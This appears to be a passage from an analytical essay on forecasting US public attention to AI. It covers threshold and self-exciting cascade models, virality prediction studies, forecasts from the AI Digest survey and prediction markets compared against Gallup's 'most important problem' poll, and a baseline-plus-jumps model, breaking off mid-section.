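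Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. That threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

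If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, and a pollster would find almost no difference between the two crowds. Yet reporters would probably describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as peaceful citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

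The general rule is short. If r(t) is the share of people who have joined by step t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than x, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when r no longer changes. Granovetter also tried thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. With a standard deviation just below 12.2, about six people in 100 rioted. With one just above 12.2, almost everyone did.

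In the model, widespread concern can stay hidden and then come out suddenly without anyone having become more concerned. The model may describe part of what happened in September 2026, when Hubinger, Marks and Benton publicly backed Coxon while still working at Anthropic. But nobody had measured their thresholds, and several earlier resignations had not led to anything similar.

In Granovetter's model, people always act at exactly their thresholds, which is unrealistic. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) modeled groups of 100 people who departed from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average. The thresholds followed the bell curve that Granovetter had found to be on the boundary between failed and nearly complete cascades. Without the random departures, in about a quarter of the groups almost everyone joined in, and in the rest the cascade failed.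 With them, the cascade succeeded in every group, because someone eventually acted before their threshold was reached and filled the gap that had stopped it.

Groups of ten stayed unpredictable, but in groups of 1,000 the cascades finished even sooner, which is mildly encouraging for forecasting the behavior of a whole country. But when people were initially more reluctant, randomness made the outcome harder to predict, because a chance act could start a cascade in a group that would otherwise have stayed quiet. The model suggests that a large population on the edge of speaking up probably will, but its steps have no fixed length, so it can't be used to predict whether this will take a week or ten years.

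### A model of attention that feeds on itself

A Hawkes process, or self-exciting process, is a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. An event here is one act of attention, such as watching a video, posting about it or publishing an article. Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, write the expected rate of events at time t as

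λ(t) = V(t) + Σ μᵢ φ(t − tᵢ).

The sum covers every earlier event i, which happened at time tᵢ. V(t) is the rate of events with outside causes, such as a disaster or a product release. μᵢ is the number of further events that event i triggers directly, and φ describes how long people take to respond.

The average value of μᵢ is the branching ratio, n, which *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (2017) treats as an informal measure of virality. One outside event directly triggers n others on average. Those trigger n² more, and the next generation has n³, as *Expecting to be HIP* (2016) sets out. If n is below 1, the average total, including the first event, is

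1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1 / (1 − n).

The table shows how fast this total grows as n approaches 1. The standard deviations are based on a Poisson distribution, in which the number of events that each event triggers varies randomly around an average of n.

| Branching ratio (n) | Average total events | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 87 |
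| 0.99 | 100 | 995 |

When n is close to 1, a small error in estimating it causes a large error in the forecast. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the average total from 50 to 100 events. Even if n were known exactly, individual outcomes would vary too much to forecast well. At n = 0.9, about 41% of initial events trigger nothing at all, while a few trigger hundreds of others.

If n is above 1, each generation is larger than the last on average, and growth continues until something changes, for example until most people have heard the news. But a cascade can die out by chance while it is small, and at n = 1.1 this happens more than 80% of the time. So if one warning fails to spread, that is weak evidence that the public isn't ready to listen to the next.

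### Outside shocks and internal spread

The shape of a jump in attention can help show what caused it. Crane and Sornette illustrate this with Google searches. Searches for "tsunami" shot up after the Indian Ocean disaster of December 2004 and then declined slowly. Searches for a Harry Potter film climbed before its release and fell at a similar pace afterwards.

Crane and Sornette tested the idea on daily views of nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months. About 90% of the videos had little activity or only random variation, which left about 500,000 with bursts to study. They assumed the chance of responding after a delay of t falls in proportion to 1/t^(1+θ), so long delays are uncommon but not negligible. Under that assumption, views should fall after a peak in proportion to 1/t^p, where p depends on the cause of the burst.

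| Cause of the burst | Growth before the peak | Predicted p | Most common p in the data | Daily views after 10 days, compared with after one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shock, little sharing | Very little | 1 + θ | 1.4 | 4% |
| Outside shock, much sharing (n near 1) | Very little | 1 − θ | 0.6 | 25% |
| Internal spread (n near 1) | Substantial | 1 − 2θ | 0.2 | 63% |

A single value, θ = 0.4, accounts for all three rates of decay, which is good evidence for the model. But Crane and Sornette sorted the videos by the share of views that came on the peak day, and a video that gets more than 80% of its views in one day has to fade quickly. Growth before the peak is a better test, and the videos with the slowest decay did have much more of it, as the model predicts.

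Attention can rise gradually before a scheduled event even when few people are spreading the word themselves. A studio announces a film's release date and advertises for weeks, so the searches for Harry Potter could have grown without much word of mouth. The dates of climate summits and elections are also known in advance. A gradual rise is therefore better evidence of word of mouth when no scheduled event explains it.

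Coxon's thread fits the model only partly. It began suddenly, like an outside shock, but its views then fell faster than was typical in any of the three YouTube groups. If views had fallen from 115 million on the first day with p = 1.4, the thread would have had about 18 million a day from the third day to the fifth, but it had about 6 million. Decay rates from one website evidently can't be applied to another. A single post's decay rate can't be applied to its subject either, since people were still reading about AI and extinction weeks later.

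Early decay can also be misleading. *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises* explains that if n is high but below 1, attention may first decline at the slow rate and later switch to the fast one. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first few weeks' decline would then expect the attention to last longer than it does.

### How well can researchers predict what will spread?

Ideally, researchers would measure how much of success is luck by running history several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did this with music. On their website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Most of the participants were recruited from a site for teenagers. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how many times earlier participants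 had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

Seeing the download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular in all eight worlds. It also made success less predictable, because the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were larger when the website listed songs in order of popularity. The researchers judged quality by what people downloaded when they couldn't see the counts. By that standard, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th out of 48 for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

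More research on the songs or the listeners couldn't have removed this uncertainty, because every world had the same songs and randomly assigned listeners. Salganik and colleagues suspected that social influence is stronger outside the laboratory, where advertising and media coverage add to it.

False signals of popularity can also become true. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' displayed popularity. For most songs, the false popularity or unpopularity became real, though the very best songs eventually recovered. Fake accounts that make a subject look popular might therefore attract some real attention to it.

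Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, asked how well anyone could predict the spread of a tweet before the first person shared it. They used 852 million tweets containing links from February 2015, training their models on the first three weeks and testing them on the last week. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in retweet counts that a model explains. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means they are perfect. They also simulated billions of cascades on an artificial network, where they knew exactly how contagious each item was.

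| What the model knew | R² |
|---|---|
| The tweet's content, and how earlier tweets of the same link had done | Below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers | Nearly 0.2 |
| The same, plus how the user's earlier tweets had done | 0.42 |
| The best result, for tweets with complete data | 0.48 |
| Simulation: everything, with all items equally contagious | 0.93 |
| Simulation: everything, with contagiousness varying by 15% | 0.60 |

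Even the best predictions on real tweets had large errors. With an R² of 0.48, the typical error was only 28% smaller than it would be from always guessing the average, since √(1 − 0.48) = 0.72. Using only the user's past success worked almost as well as using all the information, so Martin and colleagues doubted that more data would help much.

The simulations support that view, because some uncertainty remained even with perfect knowledge. Real forecasters also have to estimate how contagious something is, and small errors in that estimate make predictions much less accurate. In one simulation, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error grew from 20% to 30%. But the artificial network was much simpler than Twitter, so these figures don't measure the limit on how accurately real cascades can be predicted.

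Forecasters can predict averages much better than individual cascades. Martin and colleagues discuss an earlier Twitter study whose model explained only about a third of the variation between individual cascades, but whose average predictions matched average outcomes almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). A forecaster may know quite accurately how often a certain kind of post takes off, with little idea which ones will.

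Prediction gets easier once something has begun to spread. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) studied 150,572 Facebook photos with at least five reshares. About half reached ten, so guessing whether a photo would do so would be right 50% of the time. A model using data up to the fifth reshare was right 79.5% of the time. Speed was the most useful clue. Timing alone gave 78% accuracy, though a model with everything except timing still reached 72%. The photo and its caption alone gave only 56%. Accuracy improved as the model received data on more reshares, even though it then had to predict whether a larger number would double.

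Cheng and colleagues also compared copies of the same photo that different people had posted separately. The copies varied widely in success, as the songs had in different worlds. But given the early reshares of ten copies, the model identified the most successful one 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Much of the luck comes early, so a forecaster who waits can see some of its results.

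This success is compatible with the poor results for tweets. Martin and colleagues call the use of early growth "peeking", since it amounts to predicting that something will succeed tomorrow because it is succeeding today. Doubling from five reshares to ten is also modest growth. Among photos that eventually had at least 1,000 reshares, the first few reshares were much less useful for predicting which would grow largest. The data also imply that the chance of reaching m times the current size is roughly 1/m, so a photo with 100 reshares would have about a one in ten chance of reaching 1,000.

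Researchers are still working on forecasts that use early data. *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* (2025) compares forecasts made after watching a meme for different lengths of time. *Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality* (2026) covers posts on X between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly about technology, AI and startups. Its model predicts how a post grows over time when the post's eventual scale is already known, but not which posts will go viral. The researchers trained it on 348 posts and tested it on 86. The results may apply only to those months because X often changes its recommendation algorithm.

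### From songs and posts to national issues

Researchers can study millions of posts, but they can't rerun September 2026 to count how often the public ignores Coxon. The music experiment suggests that if they could rerun it eight times, the public might ignore him in several of them. It also suggests that explanations of why his warning succeeded will sound more convincing than they should.

The accuracy figures don't apply to national issues. Martin and colleagues expect most other social systems to be less predictable than Twitter, where they had unusually good data. But some questions about national attention are easy to forecast. Gallup's figure for computers and technology was 1% or lower in every month from January to October 2026, so a forecast of no change from the previous month would have been almost exactly right each time. It is harder to predict the rare month when such a forecast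 fails badly.

An issue also gets more chances than a post. A post that nobody shares on its first day rarely spreads later, but the concern behind it can last for years and draw attention after another event. Granovetter makes a similar point about riots. If each incident in a city has a 10% chance of turning into a large riot, a city with one incident has a 90% chance of avoiding a large riot, but a city with ten has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰), even though its residents are no angrier. A forecaster may find it easier to estimate how many accidents, releases and resignations are coming than to guess which of them will cause a jump. However, the calculation assumes that the incidents are independent, and repeated warnings about AI could either build on one another or make people stop listening.

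Early growth also predicts later attention less well for an issue than for a post. By September 9, 2026, Coxon's thread was clearly spreading extraordinarily fast, and a model like Cheng and colleagues' might have predicted its views over the next few days quite well. But a forecast of a large rise in Gallup's figure would have been wrong.

Luck seems to have limits, since the best songs rarely failed completely. An issue that directly affects many people's jobs or bills may therefore be unlikely to stay obscure forever, even if any one warning about it is ignored. But Salganik and colleagues could measure a song's quality by watching a group of people who didn't know what others had chosen. No such group exists for national issues, because everyone who follows the news has already seen what other people are paying attention to.

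## How well have forecasters predicted attention to AI?

In the one large test so far, forecasters expected the share of Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem to be about three times what it was. The same forecasters predicted progress in AI's abilities well but greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Most other public forecasts of attention to AI have not been resolved yet, and some depend more on how the question defines attention than on what the public does.

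### The AI Digest survey for 2025

From November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts of the state of AI at the end of 2025. Its survey had 421 respondents after filtering (AI Digest, 2025). They could skip any question, and 317 answered the one about public attention.

Most of the forecasters came through AI Digest's posts on X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, a research group that analyzed the results, 73% claimed professional or academic experience in AI, though four fifths of those had five years or less. Their views were far from typical. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

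For the question on attention, respondents forecast what share of Americans would "identify computers/technology advancement as the US's most important problem" in Gallup's most important problem poll. The answer would be the average of Gallup's four most recent monthly figures on December 31, 2025. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, copied the question. Under Manifold's rules, if Gallup created a separate category for AI, the judges would add the two categories together, or use the larger one if the same people might be counted in both.

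The median forecast was 2%, and the result was 0.625%. AI Digest pointed out that reaching 2% would mean more than quadrupling within a year, to about the level of education, crime and race relations in April 2025. Epoch AI gives the starting value as 0.38% for the last four months of 2024, or 0.45% for March to December.

These decimals look more precise than they are. Gallup reported a star, meaning less than 0.5%, in October and November 2025, and 1% in December. If September was also a star and each star counted as 0.5%, the average would be

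(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 0.625.

The starting value of 0.38% similarly fits three stars and one month in which nobody mentioned technology. The measured rise could therefore come from a few respondents in each of two polls. The true share at the end of 2025 was probably below 0.625%, because every star had been rounded up.

### Would assuming no change have worked better?

A persistence forecast would have been more accurate than the respondents' forecasts of public attention, but less accurate than their forecasts of every other quantity. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for five tests of AI systems, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Gallup's question.

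| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Error of median forecast | Error of persistence forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points | 26 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points |
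| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points | 48 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points | 39 points |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14 billion | $26 billion |
| Technology as most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |

The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median from afterwards was about 10 points too high. Combining the two groups gave an almost exactly correct forecast. But even the separate medians were closer than the persistence forecast, and the respondents did reasonably well on the other tests, apart from Cybench.

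The revenue error was large in dollars but smaller than the attention error as a ratio. The median forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9 for revenue and too high by a factor of 3.2 for attention. Part of the revenue error came from the outdated starting value of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' revenue was nearer $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8 times.

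Two other groups came closer to the result. A copy of the question on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, produced an estimate of 1.15%. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team ran another copy on Metaculus from February 9 to 17, 2025, and its ten forecasters estimated 1.24%. The students started about three weeks after the AI Digest survey closed, so they had slightly more information. Metaculus gives no date for the 1.15% estimate. If it came late in the year, its forecasters would already have seen most of the relevant polls. Both estimates still missed by more than twice as much as the persistence forecast.

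The averaging rule affects this comparison. If the question had used only Gallup's December figure, the answer would have been 1%. Metaculus would then have missed by 0.15 points and the students by 0.24, both better than persistence at 0.55. The AI Digest median would still have come last, with an error of 1 point.

Most respondents at least allowed for a low result. They could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and 73% of the 111 usable ranges for the attention question contained the correct figure, 0.625%. The equivalent shares were 76.5% for FrontierMath and 58% for revenue. By this measure, respondents were only a little more overconfident about public attention than about mathematics.

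### Why did respondents expect a bigger rise?

Forecasters who predicted more than 5% gave the clearest reasons. Some expected AI to affect the job market enough to frighten people, and others expected concern about AI safety to spread. Neither had happened on that scale by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI suggests that many of the others chose a small round number, such as 1% or 2%, because they thought attention would grow but stay low. This is plausible because most people find it hard to judge differences smaller than one percentage point. Even 1% was more than double the starting value, so anyone who rounded up to it forecast a large increase, perhaps without meaning to.

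The results only partly support a second suggestion, that people who work on a technology overestimate how much it matters to everyone else. Respondents underestimated AI's revenue by nearly half, so they weren't exaggerating its importance in general. Some of the people most convinced that AI would soon transform the world also did well on attention. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland reports that three of his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of very rapid AI progress, ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, and that public attention was one of the two questions on which they did especially well. But Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third overall, writes that her own attention forecast was somewhat too high.

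Epoch AI also thinks a shortage of good data hurt forecasts of AI's effects on the world. That may be true of revenue, which companies reported irregularly. It doesn't explain the attention forecasts well, because Gallup published a figure every month and anyone could have used the latest one as a forecast.

Another possibility is that some respondents gave an average when the survey wanted a median, the value that the result is equally likely to fall above or below. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90% chance that the figure stays at 0.5% and a 10% chance that some event makes it jump to 15%. Her median is 0.5%, but her average is

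0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 15% = 1.95%.

A respondent who enters 2% will look badly wrong in nine years out of ten, even though her beliefs may be reasonable. Nobody knows how many respondents did this.

The respondents got attention wrong because they misjudged the public, not the technology. Their capability forecasts were roughly right and their revenue forecasts were too low, so better information about either would probably have raised their attention forecasts even further.

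### Forecasts that are still open

The best-known open question about attention to AI is Metaculus' *When will concern about artificial intelligence go mainstream in the United States?* (2023). It opened in May 2023 and can stay open until the end of 2034. In December 2024 the median answer was January 15, 2026, in a version that paired the question with one about the presidential debates (Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*). By July 2025 the median was April 26, 2026, and by that autumn it was December 8, 2026.

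A sound forecast can have a median date that keeps moving back. Suppose that each month, if concern hasn't yet gone mainstream, there is a 5% chance that it will. The median wait is then always about 13 or 14 months, so the median date moves back by a month whenever a month passes without the event. The Metaculus median fits this pattern, as it was 13 months away in December 2024 and 13 to 15 months away in the autumn of 2025. The forecasters were also very unsure, and in July 2025 they gave a one in four chance to dates after October 6, 2027.

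A bigger difficulty is that reasonable definitions of "mainstream" give opposite answers. Since 2023, Pew Research Center polls have found that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, so by that standard concern was mainstream within months of the forecasting question opening. By the standard of Gallup's poll question, concern was still not mainstream in October 2026.

Metaculus (2025) also opened a question that June with a much clearer measure, the share of Americans who will name AI or technology as the most important problem in January 2028. The estimate fell from 19.3% in 2025 to 11.7% by July 2026. The number of forecasters shown also fell, from 136 to 96, so the drop may partly reflect a change in whose forecasts were counted.

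To reach even the lower estimate of 11.7%, AI's share would have to grow almost twelvefold in 15 months, from 1% in October 2026. That would put AI about level with inflation and the cost of living, which Gallup recorded at 11% in April 2026. The higher estimate would have put it level with immigration, which was near its recent peak at 19% in December 2025. Forecasters on the site listed reasons to expect less, including that all technology issues together had stayed under 0.5% despite three years of AI news, and that even major issues such as democracy were at only about 5%.

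Cotra made a more cautious forecast for Gallup's December 2026 poll. Her median was 2%, with a one in five chance of 1% or less and a one in five chance of 7% or more. She called the measure awkward and would have preferred to track AI's typical rank among people's issues, but knew of no regular poll that did so.

AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026, with a deadline of January 25. This time the public opinion question was about attitudes, and respondents forecast the result of the year's last YouGov poll on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The score is the percentage who think the benefits are greater minus the percentage who think the drawbacks are. The latest score when the survey opened was −11 points. Lifland decides whether a poll is similar enough to count, and the question has no answer if YouGov publishes nothing comparable in the second half of the year. Traders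 on Manifold's copy of the question gave a score below −10 about a 61% chance.

A change of a few points is easier to detect with the 2026 question than with Gallup's, because large shares of the public give each answer. But the 2026 question measures something close to concern, so a good forecast of the YouGov score would be little evidence that anyone can forecast salience.

### How the wording decides the outcome

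In February 2023, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave a 20% chance that AI would be a bigger political issue than abortion in 2028. He gave 20% to the two being equal and 60% to AI being smaller, according to *5 Year Predictions* (2023) on the blog Bayesian Investor. That blog's author, Peter McCluskey, gave the same three outcomes 55%, 25% and 20%. Changing "bigger" to "at least as big" would raise Alexander's probability from 20% to 40% and McCluskey's from 55% to 80%.

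Manifold's traders have since bet on several versions of the comparison, and on related questions about how prominent AI will be in 2028.

| What has to be true in 2028 | How the answer is decided | Odds in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is at least as big an issue as abortion | Alexander's judgment of election talk, money and political conversation | 83% (March) |
| AI is at least as big an issue as abortion | Funding | 83% (April) |
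| AI ranks at least as high as abortion | Gallup's most important problem question | 75% (April), 60% (May) |
| AI is among voters' top five issues | Share who tell Gallup it is extremely or very important | 64% (May) |

Manifold's *In 2028, will AI be at least as big a political issue as abortion?* is by far the most popular of these, with about 2,600 traders. One trader argued that AI was ahead on money, citing a New York Times article that put spending by pro-AI groups at about $80 million in 2025. Another replied that abortion has single-issue voters and AI has almost none. If both are right, the result will depend on how Alexander weighs money against votes.

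The Gallup version sets a very low bar, though it sounds stricter, because hardly anyone names either technology or abortion. Each stood at 1% in October 2026. In the seven polls from October 2025 to April 2026, technology was level with abortion in December and January, ahead of it in April and behind it in the other four. Each time they differed, one was at 1% and the other was below 0.5%, a gap that one or two respondents can decide.

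If nothing changed before 2028, AI would therefore have about a three in seven chance of ranking at least as high as abortion in any single poll. But if one such month in the whole year were enough, the chance would be

1 − (4/7)¹² = 99.9%,

assuming that the months are independent. A forecaster would need to know whether one poll, any poll or the yearly average counts before thinking about AI at all. Technology could also meet the condition with 0.6% of the public behind it, so a "yes" would be no evidence that AI had become a leading issue.

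Some traders overestimate how many people name well-known issues in open-ended surveys. In a December 2025 discussion on Manifold, one trader correctly objected that a survey with a list of issues would give different results from an open-ended one. He guessed that without a list, about 1% of Americans would name AI, 5% climate change and 10% abortion. Gallup's figure that month was 1% for all three.

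A different problem with the top-five version is that people rate each issue separately, so AI could score well on it while staying near zero on the open-ended question. Limiting people to two choices gives a result in between. The Argument, a political magazine, found that 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues.

Rules about which news coverage counts can be just as decisive. Traders in a small Manifold market bet on the year in which an AI story will first lead at least two major outlets for three days in a row. In October 2025 the market's 16 traders gave 2026 a 44% chance. The story must be about what AI can do or has done, not merely about regulation, politics or company announcements. The surge of September 2026 began with a resignation and a colleague's estimate of the risk of extinction, so people could reasonably disagree about whether it qualified, however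 many days it led the news.

### Do the errors point in the same direction?

Forecasts based on Gallup's question have mostly been too high. In September 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 44% chance that technology would reach 2% in a Gallup poll by the end of the year and a 21% chance that it would reach 5%, but it reached neither. They also gave it a 53% chance of reaching 1%, which implies an 83% chance (0.44 / 0.53) of reaching 2% if it reached 1%. That is hard to believe, because rounding alone can produce a 1%.

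The same traders were too pessimistic about the lowest threshold. By mid-December, the odds on Manifold of reaching 1% had fallen to 22%, but Gallup's December poll showed 1%. If the true share were steady at 0.4%, roughly a third of polls would still show 1% after rounding, so a forecaster who considered only sampling error would have done better than the market on all three thresholds. However, these markets attracted little money, so a few careless bets could have set the odds.

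Alexander thinks he made the opposite mistake. In *Links For December 2025*, he wrote that if survey results from the pollster David Shor were to be taken seriously, AI was already a bigger political issue than abortion and his own 20% forecast had been too low. His evidence was weaker than that suggests, since early in 2026 Shor's firm ranked AI above abortion but only 29th out of 39 issues. Alexander was also judging a forecast about 2028 more than two years early.

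On another Metaculus question, forecasters gave a 75% chance that the mainstream media would discuss an AI arms race, and in March 2025 the media did. But this was an easy test, because so many outlets were covering AI.

These cases suggest that forecasters overestimate how many people will put AI first, and may underestimate the money, conversation and news coverage around it. The evidence for the underestimate is mainly Alexander's assessment of his own forecasts. More forecasts support the overestimate, but they aren't independent, because the AI Digest survey, both Metaculus copies and the Manifold thresholds all depended on the same few Gallup polls in the same year. If an event in November 2025 had pushed technology to 5% in those polls, nearly all of these forecasts would have been too low.

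The number of respondents doesn't help with this, because 317 people forecasting one outcome provide one test of whether people like them tend to overshoot. Suppose that before the survey there was an even chance that such forecasters were biased upward, and that a biased group overshoots in 90% of years and an unbiased one in 50%. After one overshoot, the chance that they are biased is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 64%.

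A second overshoot in a separate year would raise it to 76%. Cotra's median of 2% will also be too high unless technology's share at least doubles between October and December 2026. But this is one person's forecast, and she gave a 20% chance to a result that low.

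## How should a forecaster model the arrival of attention?

Repeating Gallup's latest figure would have beaten AI Digest's respondents in 2025, but a forecaster who always does that will miss every jump. A better method starts from the latest figure and adds an explicit chance that something large happens:

1. Write down the measure, the threshold, how long attention must stay above it, and what happens if the pollster changes the categories.
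2. Take the latest value as the starting forecast, and use past month-to-month changes to set its normal range.
3. Find out how often similar issues have jumped past the threshold and how long they stayed there.
4. Adjust those frequencies for what is different about this technology, and record the size of each adjustment.
5. Give probabilities for the whole range of outcomes, and score them afterwards.

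The choice of measure can determine whether attention appears to have arrived, before any modelling begins. In polls from the autumn of 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), and 73% were concerned that it might threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*). But in Gallup's October poll, 1% named computers and technology as the top problem. A gap like that can last for years. In August 2010, 75% of Americans rated terrorism extremely or very important to their vote, but only 1% named it as the top problem (Gallup, 2010, *Nine Years After 9/11, Few See Terrorism as Top U.S. Problem*).

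How long the attention must last can matter just as much. After the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, 13% of Americans named guns as the top problem in March, 6% in April and 3% in May. A question about whether any single poll would reach 10% would have resolved "yes", but one about whether the three-month average would reach 10% would have resolved "no", because the average was 7%.

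A persistence forecast is very hard to beat in ordinary months. Gallup's tables for January to July 2026 contain 167 cases of a category at 1% or less with a reading for the following month. The only rise of more than two points was for war in the Middle East, which went from under 0.5% in February to 5% in March. The rest of the method is estimating how often such exceptions happen.

### A baseline plus jumps

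A simple model treats attention as a slowly moving baseline with jumps added on top:

S(t) = b(t) + Σ Jᵢ exp(−(t − tᵢ)/τ).

S(t) is the share of people who name the issue at time t, and b(t) is the baseline. Each jump i adds Jᵢ percentage points on its trigger date, tᵢ. The sum covers only jumps that have already happened. The exponential term shrinks each jump's contribution by the same proportion every month. τ (tau) is the time a jump takes to fall to 37% of its original size, so a jump's half-life is 0.69τ.

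The Parkland figures fit this model closely. Gallup (2018) put guns at under 1% in February, before the jump. If the baseline was 0.5%, the jump added 12.5 points in March, of which 5.5 remained in April and 2.5 in May. Each figure is about 45% of the one before, which makes τ about 1.2 months and the half-life about 26 days.

The model also shows how long a jump keeps an issue above a threshold, θ:

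w = τ ln(J / (θ − b)).

For guns in 2018 and a threshold of 10%, this gives 1.2 × ln(12.5 / 9.5) = 0.3 months, or about ten days after the March poll. With a baseline of 5%, the same jump would have stayed above the threshold for about five weeks. A higher baseline therefore lets smaller jumps cross the threshold and keeps every jump above it for longer.

Repeated jumps can raise the baseline. From January to November 2014, usually no more than about 2% of Americans named race relations as the top problem. The figure then reached 13% in December 2014, 8% in May 2015 and 9% in July, with drops to 3% in between (Riffkin, 2015, *Racism Edges Up Again as Most Important U.S. Problem*). After another jump, to 18% in July 2016, Gallup reported a monthly average of 9%. But the higher baseline didn't last, since the figure was 5% in July 2026. In Gallup's *Race Relations as the Nation's Most Important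 Problem*, Frank Newport, a senior scientist at Gallup, describes the record since 1939 as "a series of spikes". He calls race a latent concern that people always have in the background and mention when events remind them of it.

The simpler alternative is to add a fixed lag to the capability date. This is reasonable for a technology that spreads steadily, with more people encountering it at work or at home each year. It can also give a date decades ahead, when nobody can list the possible triggers, but that date would be very rough because the completed lags for earlier technologies ranged from −6 to 22 years. A fixed lag also implies that attention arrives once and stays, which is wrong for guns, race relations and climate change.

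The baseline-plus-jumps model does badly when attention builds without a trigger. In Gallup's table for spring 2022, the share of respondents naming inflation rose from below 3% in April 2021 to 8% in January 2022, 10% in February and 17% in March. No single event explains the rise. Prices had been going up for months, and people noticed at the shops. A forecaster can represent this as growth in b(t), but has to forecast that growth from prices rather than a list of possible triggers. Large job losses from AI could raise attention in the same way.

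### How often does an obscure issue reach 10%?

A forecaster estimating whether AI will reach 10% needs a reference class of issues that started as low as AI. Gallup has asked its question every month since March 2001. Its articles describe four issues that have since suddenly jumped from under 2% to 10% or more.

| Issue | Before the jump | First poll at 10% or more | Peak | Polls at 10% or more in the first 15 months |
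|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | Under 0.5% | 46% (October 2001) | 46% | 15 |
| Race relations | 1% | 13% (December 2014) | 13% | 1 |
| Guns | Under 1% | 13% (March 2018) | 13% | 1 |
| COVID-19 | Close to zero | 13% (March 2020) | 45% | At least 14 |

The race relations figures come from Gallup's *Racial Justice Concerns Persist Months After Floyd's Death* (2021). Terrorism was still at 19% after 11 months, and the table is based on the assumption that it stayed above 10% for all 15 months. COVID-19 was at 20% in April 2021 (Gallup, 2021) and had fallen to 8% by July, according to *Fewer Americans Cite COVID-19 As Most Important Problem* (2021).

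The table leaves out several large jumps because the issues started too high. Race relations rose from 5% to 18% in 2016 and from 4% to 19% in 2020, after a police officer killed George Floyd. Terrorism rose from 3% to 16% in December 2015 (The Washington Times, 2015). The table also leaves out the rise in race relations from almost nothing to 15% after the 1992 Los Angeles riots, because Gallup wasn't asking the question every month then.

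Four jumps are only meaningful in relation to how many issues could have jumped. In July 2026, 28 of Gallup's 48 categories were at 1% or less. If that number is typical, there were 28 such issues for 25.6 years, or 717 issue-years. The rate is then

4 / 717 = 0.56% per issue per year.

The list comes from Gallup's own articles, so it could be missing some cases, and the number of categories has changed over time. But even if there were actually eight jumps, the rate would be only about 1% a year.

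At least two other issues reached 10% more gradually. Inflation did so in 2022, and the Iraq War, which nobody would have named before a war was in prospect, was the most common answer for much of 2003 to 2008. Both stayed high for years, so once-obscure issues may spend as much time above 10% after gradual rises as after sudden jumps. A model that includes only jumps would miss the gradual rises.

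Some issues jumped but stopped short of 10%. Mentions of guns rose from almost none to 4% after the Newtown school shooting in December 2012, and peaked at 6% two months later (Gallup). They rose again from 1% to 7% between March and April 2023, after a series of shootings (Gallup). War in the Middle East peaked at 8% in April 2026. Of the seven sudden rises from under 2% described here, these three peaked below 10%.

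### What should change the rate for AI?

The rate of 0.56% a year is for an ordinary low-ranking issue, and AI isn't one. A forecaster can adjust for this by treating the hazard rate, the chance per year of a first large jump given that none has happened yet, as a product:

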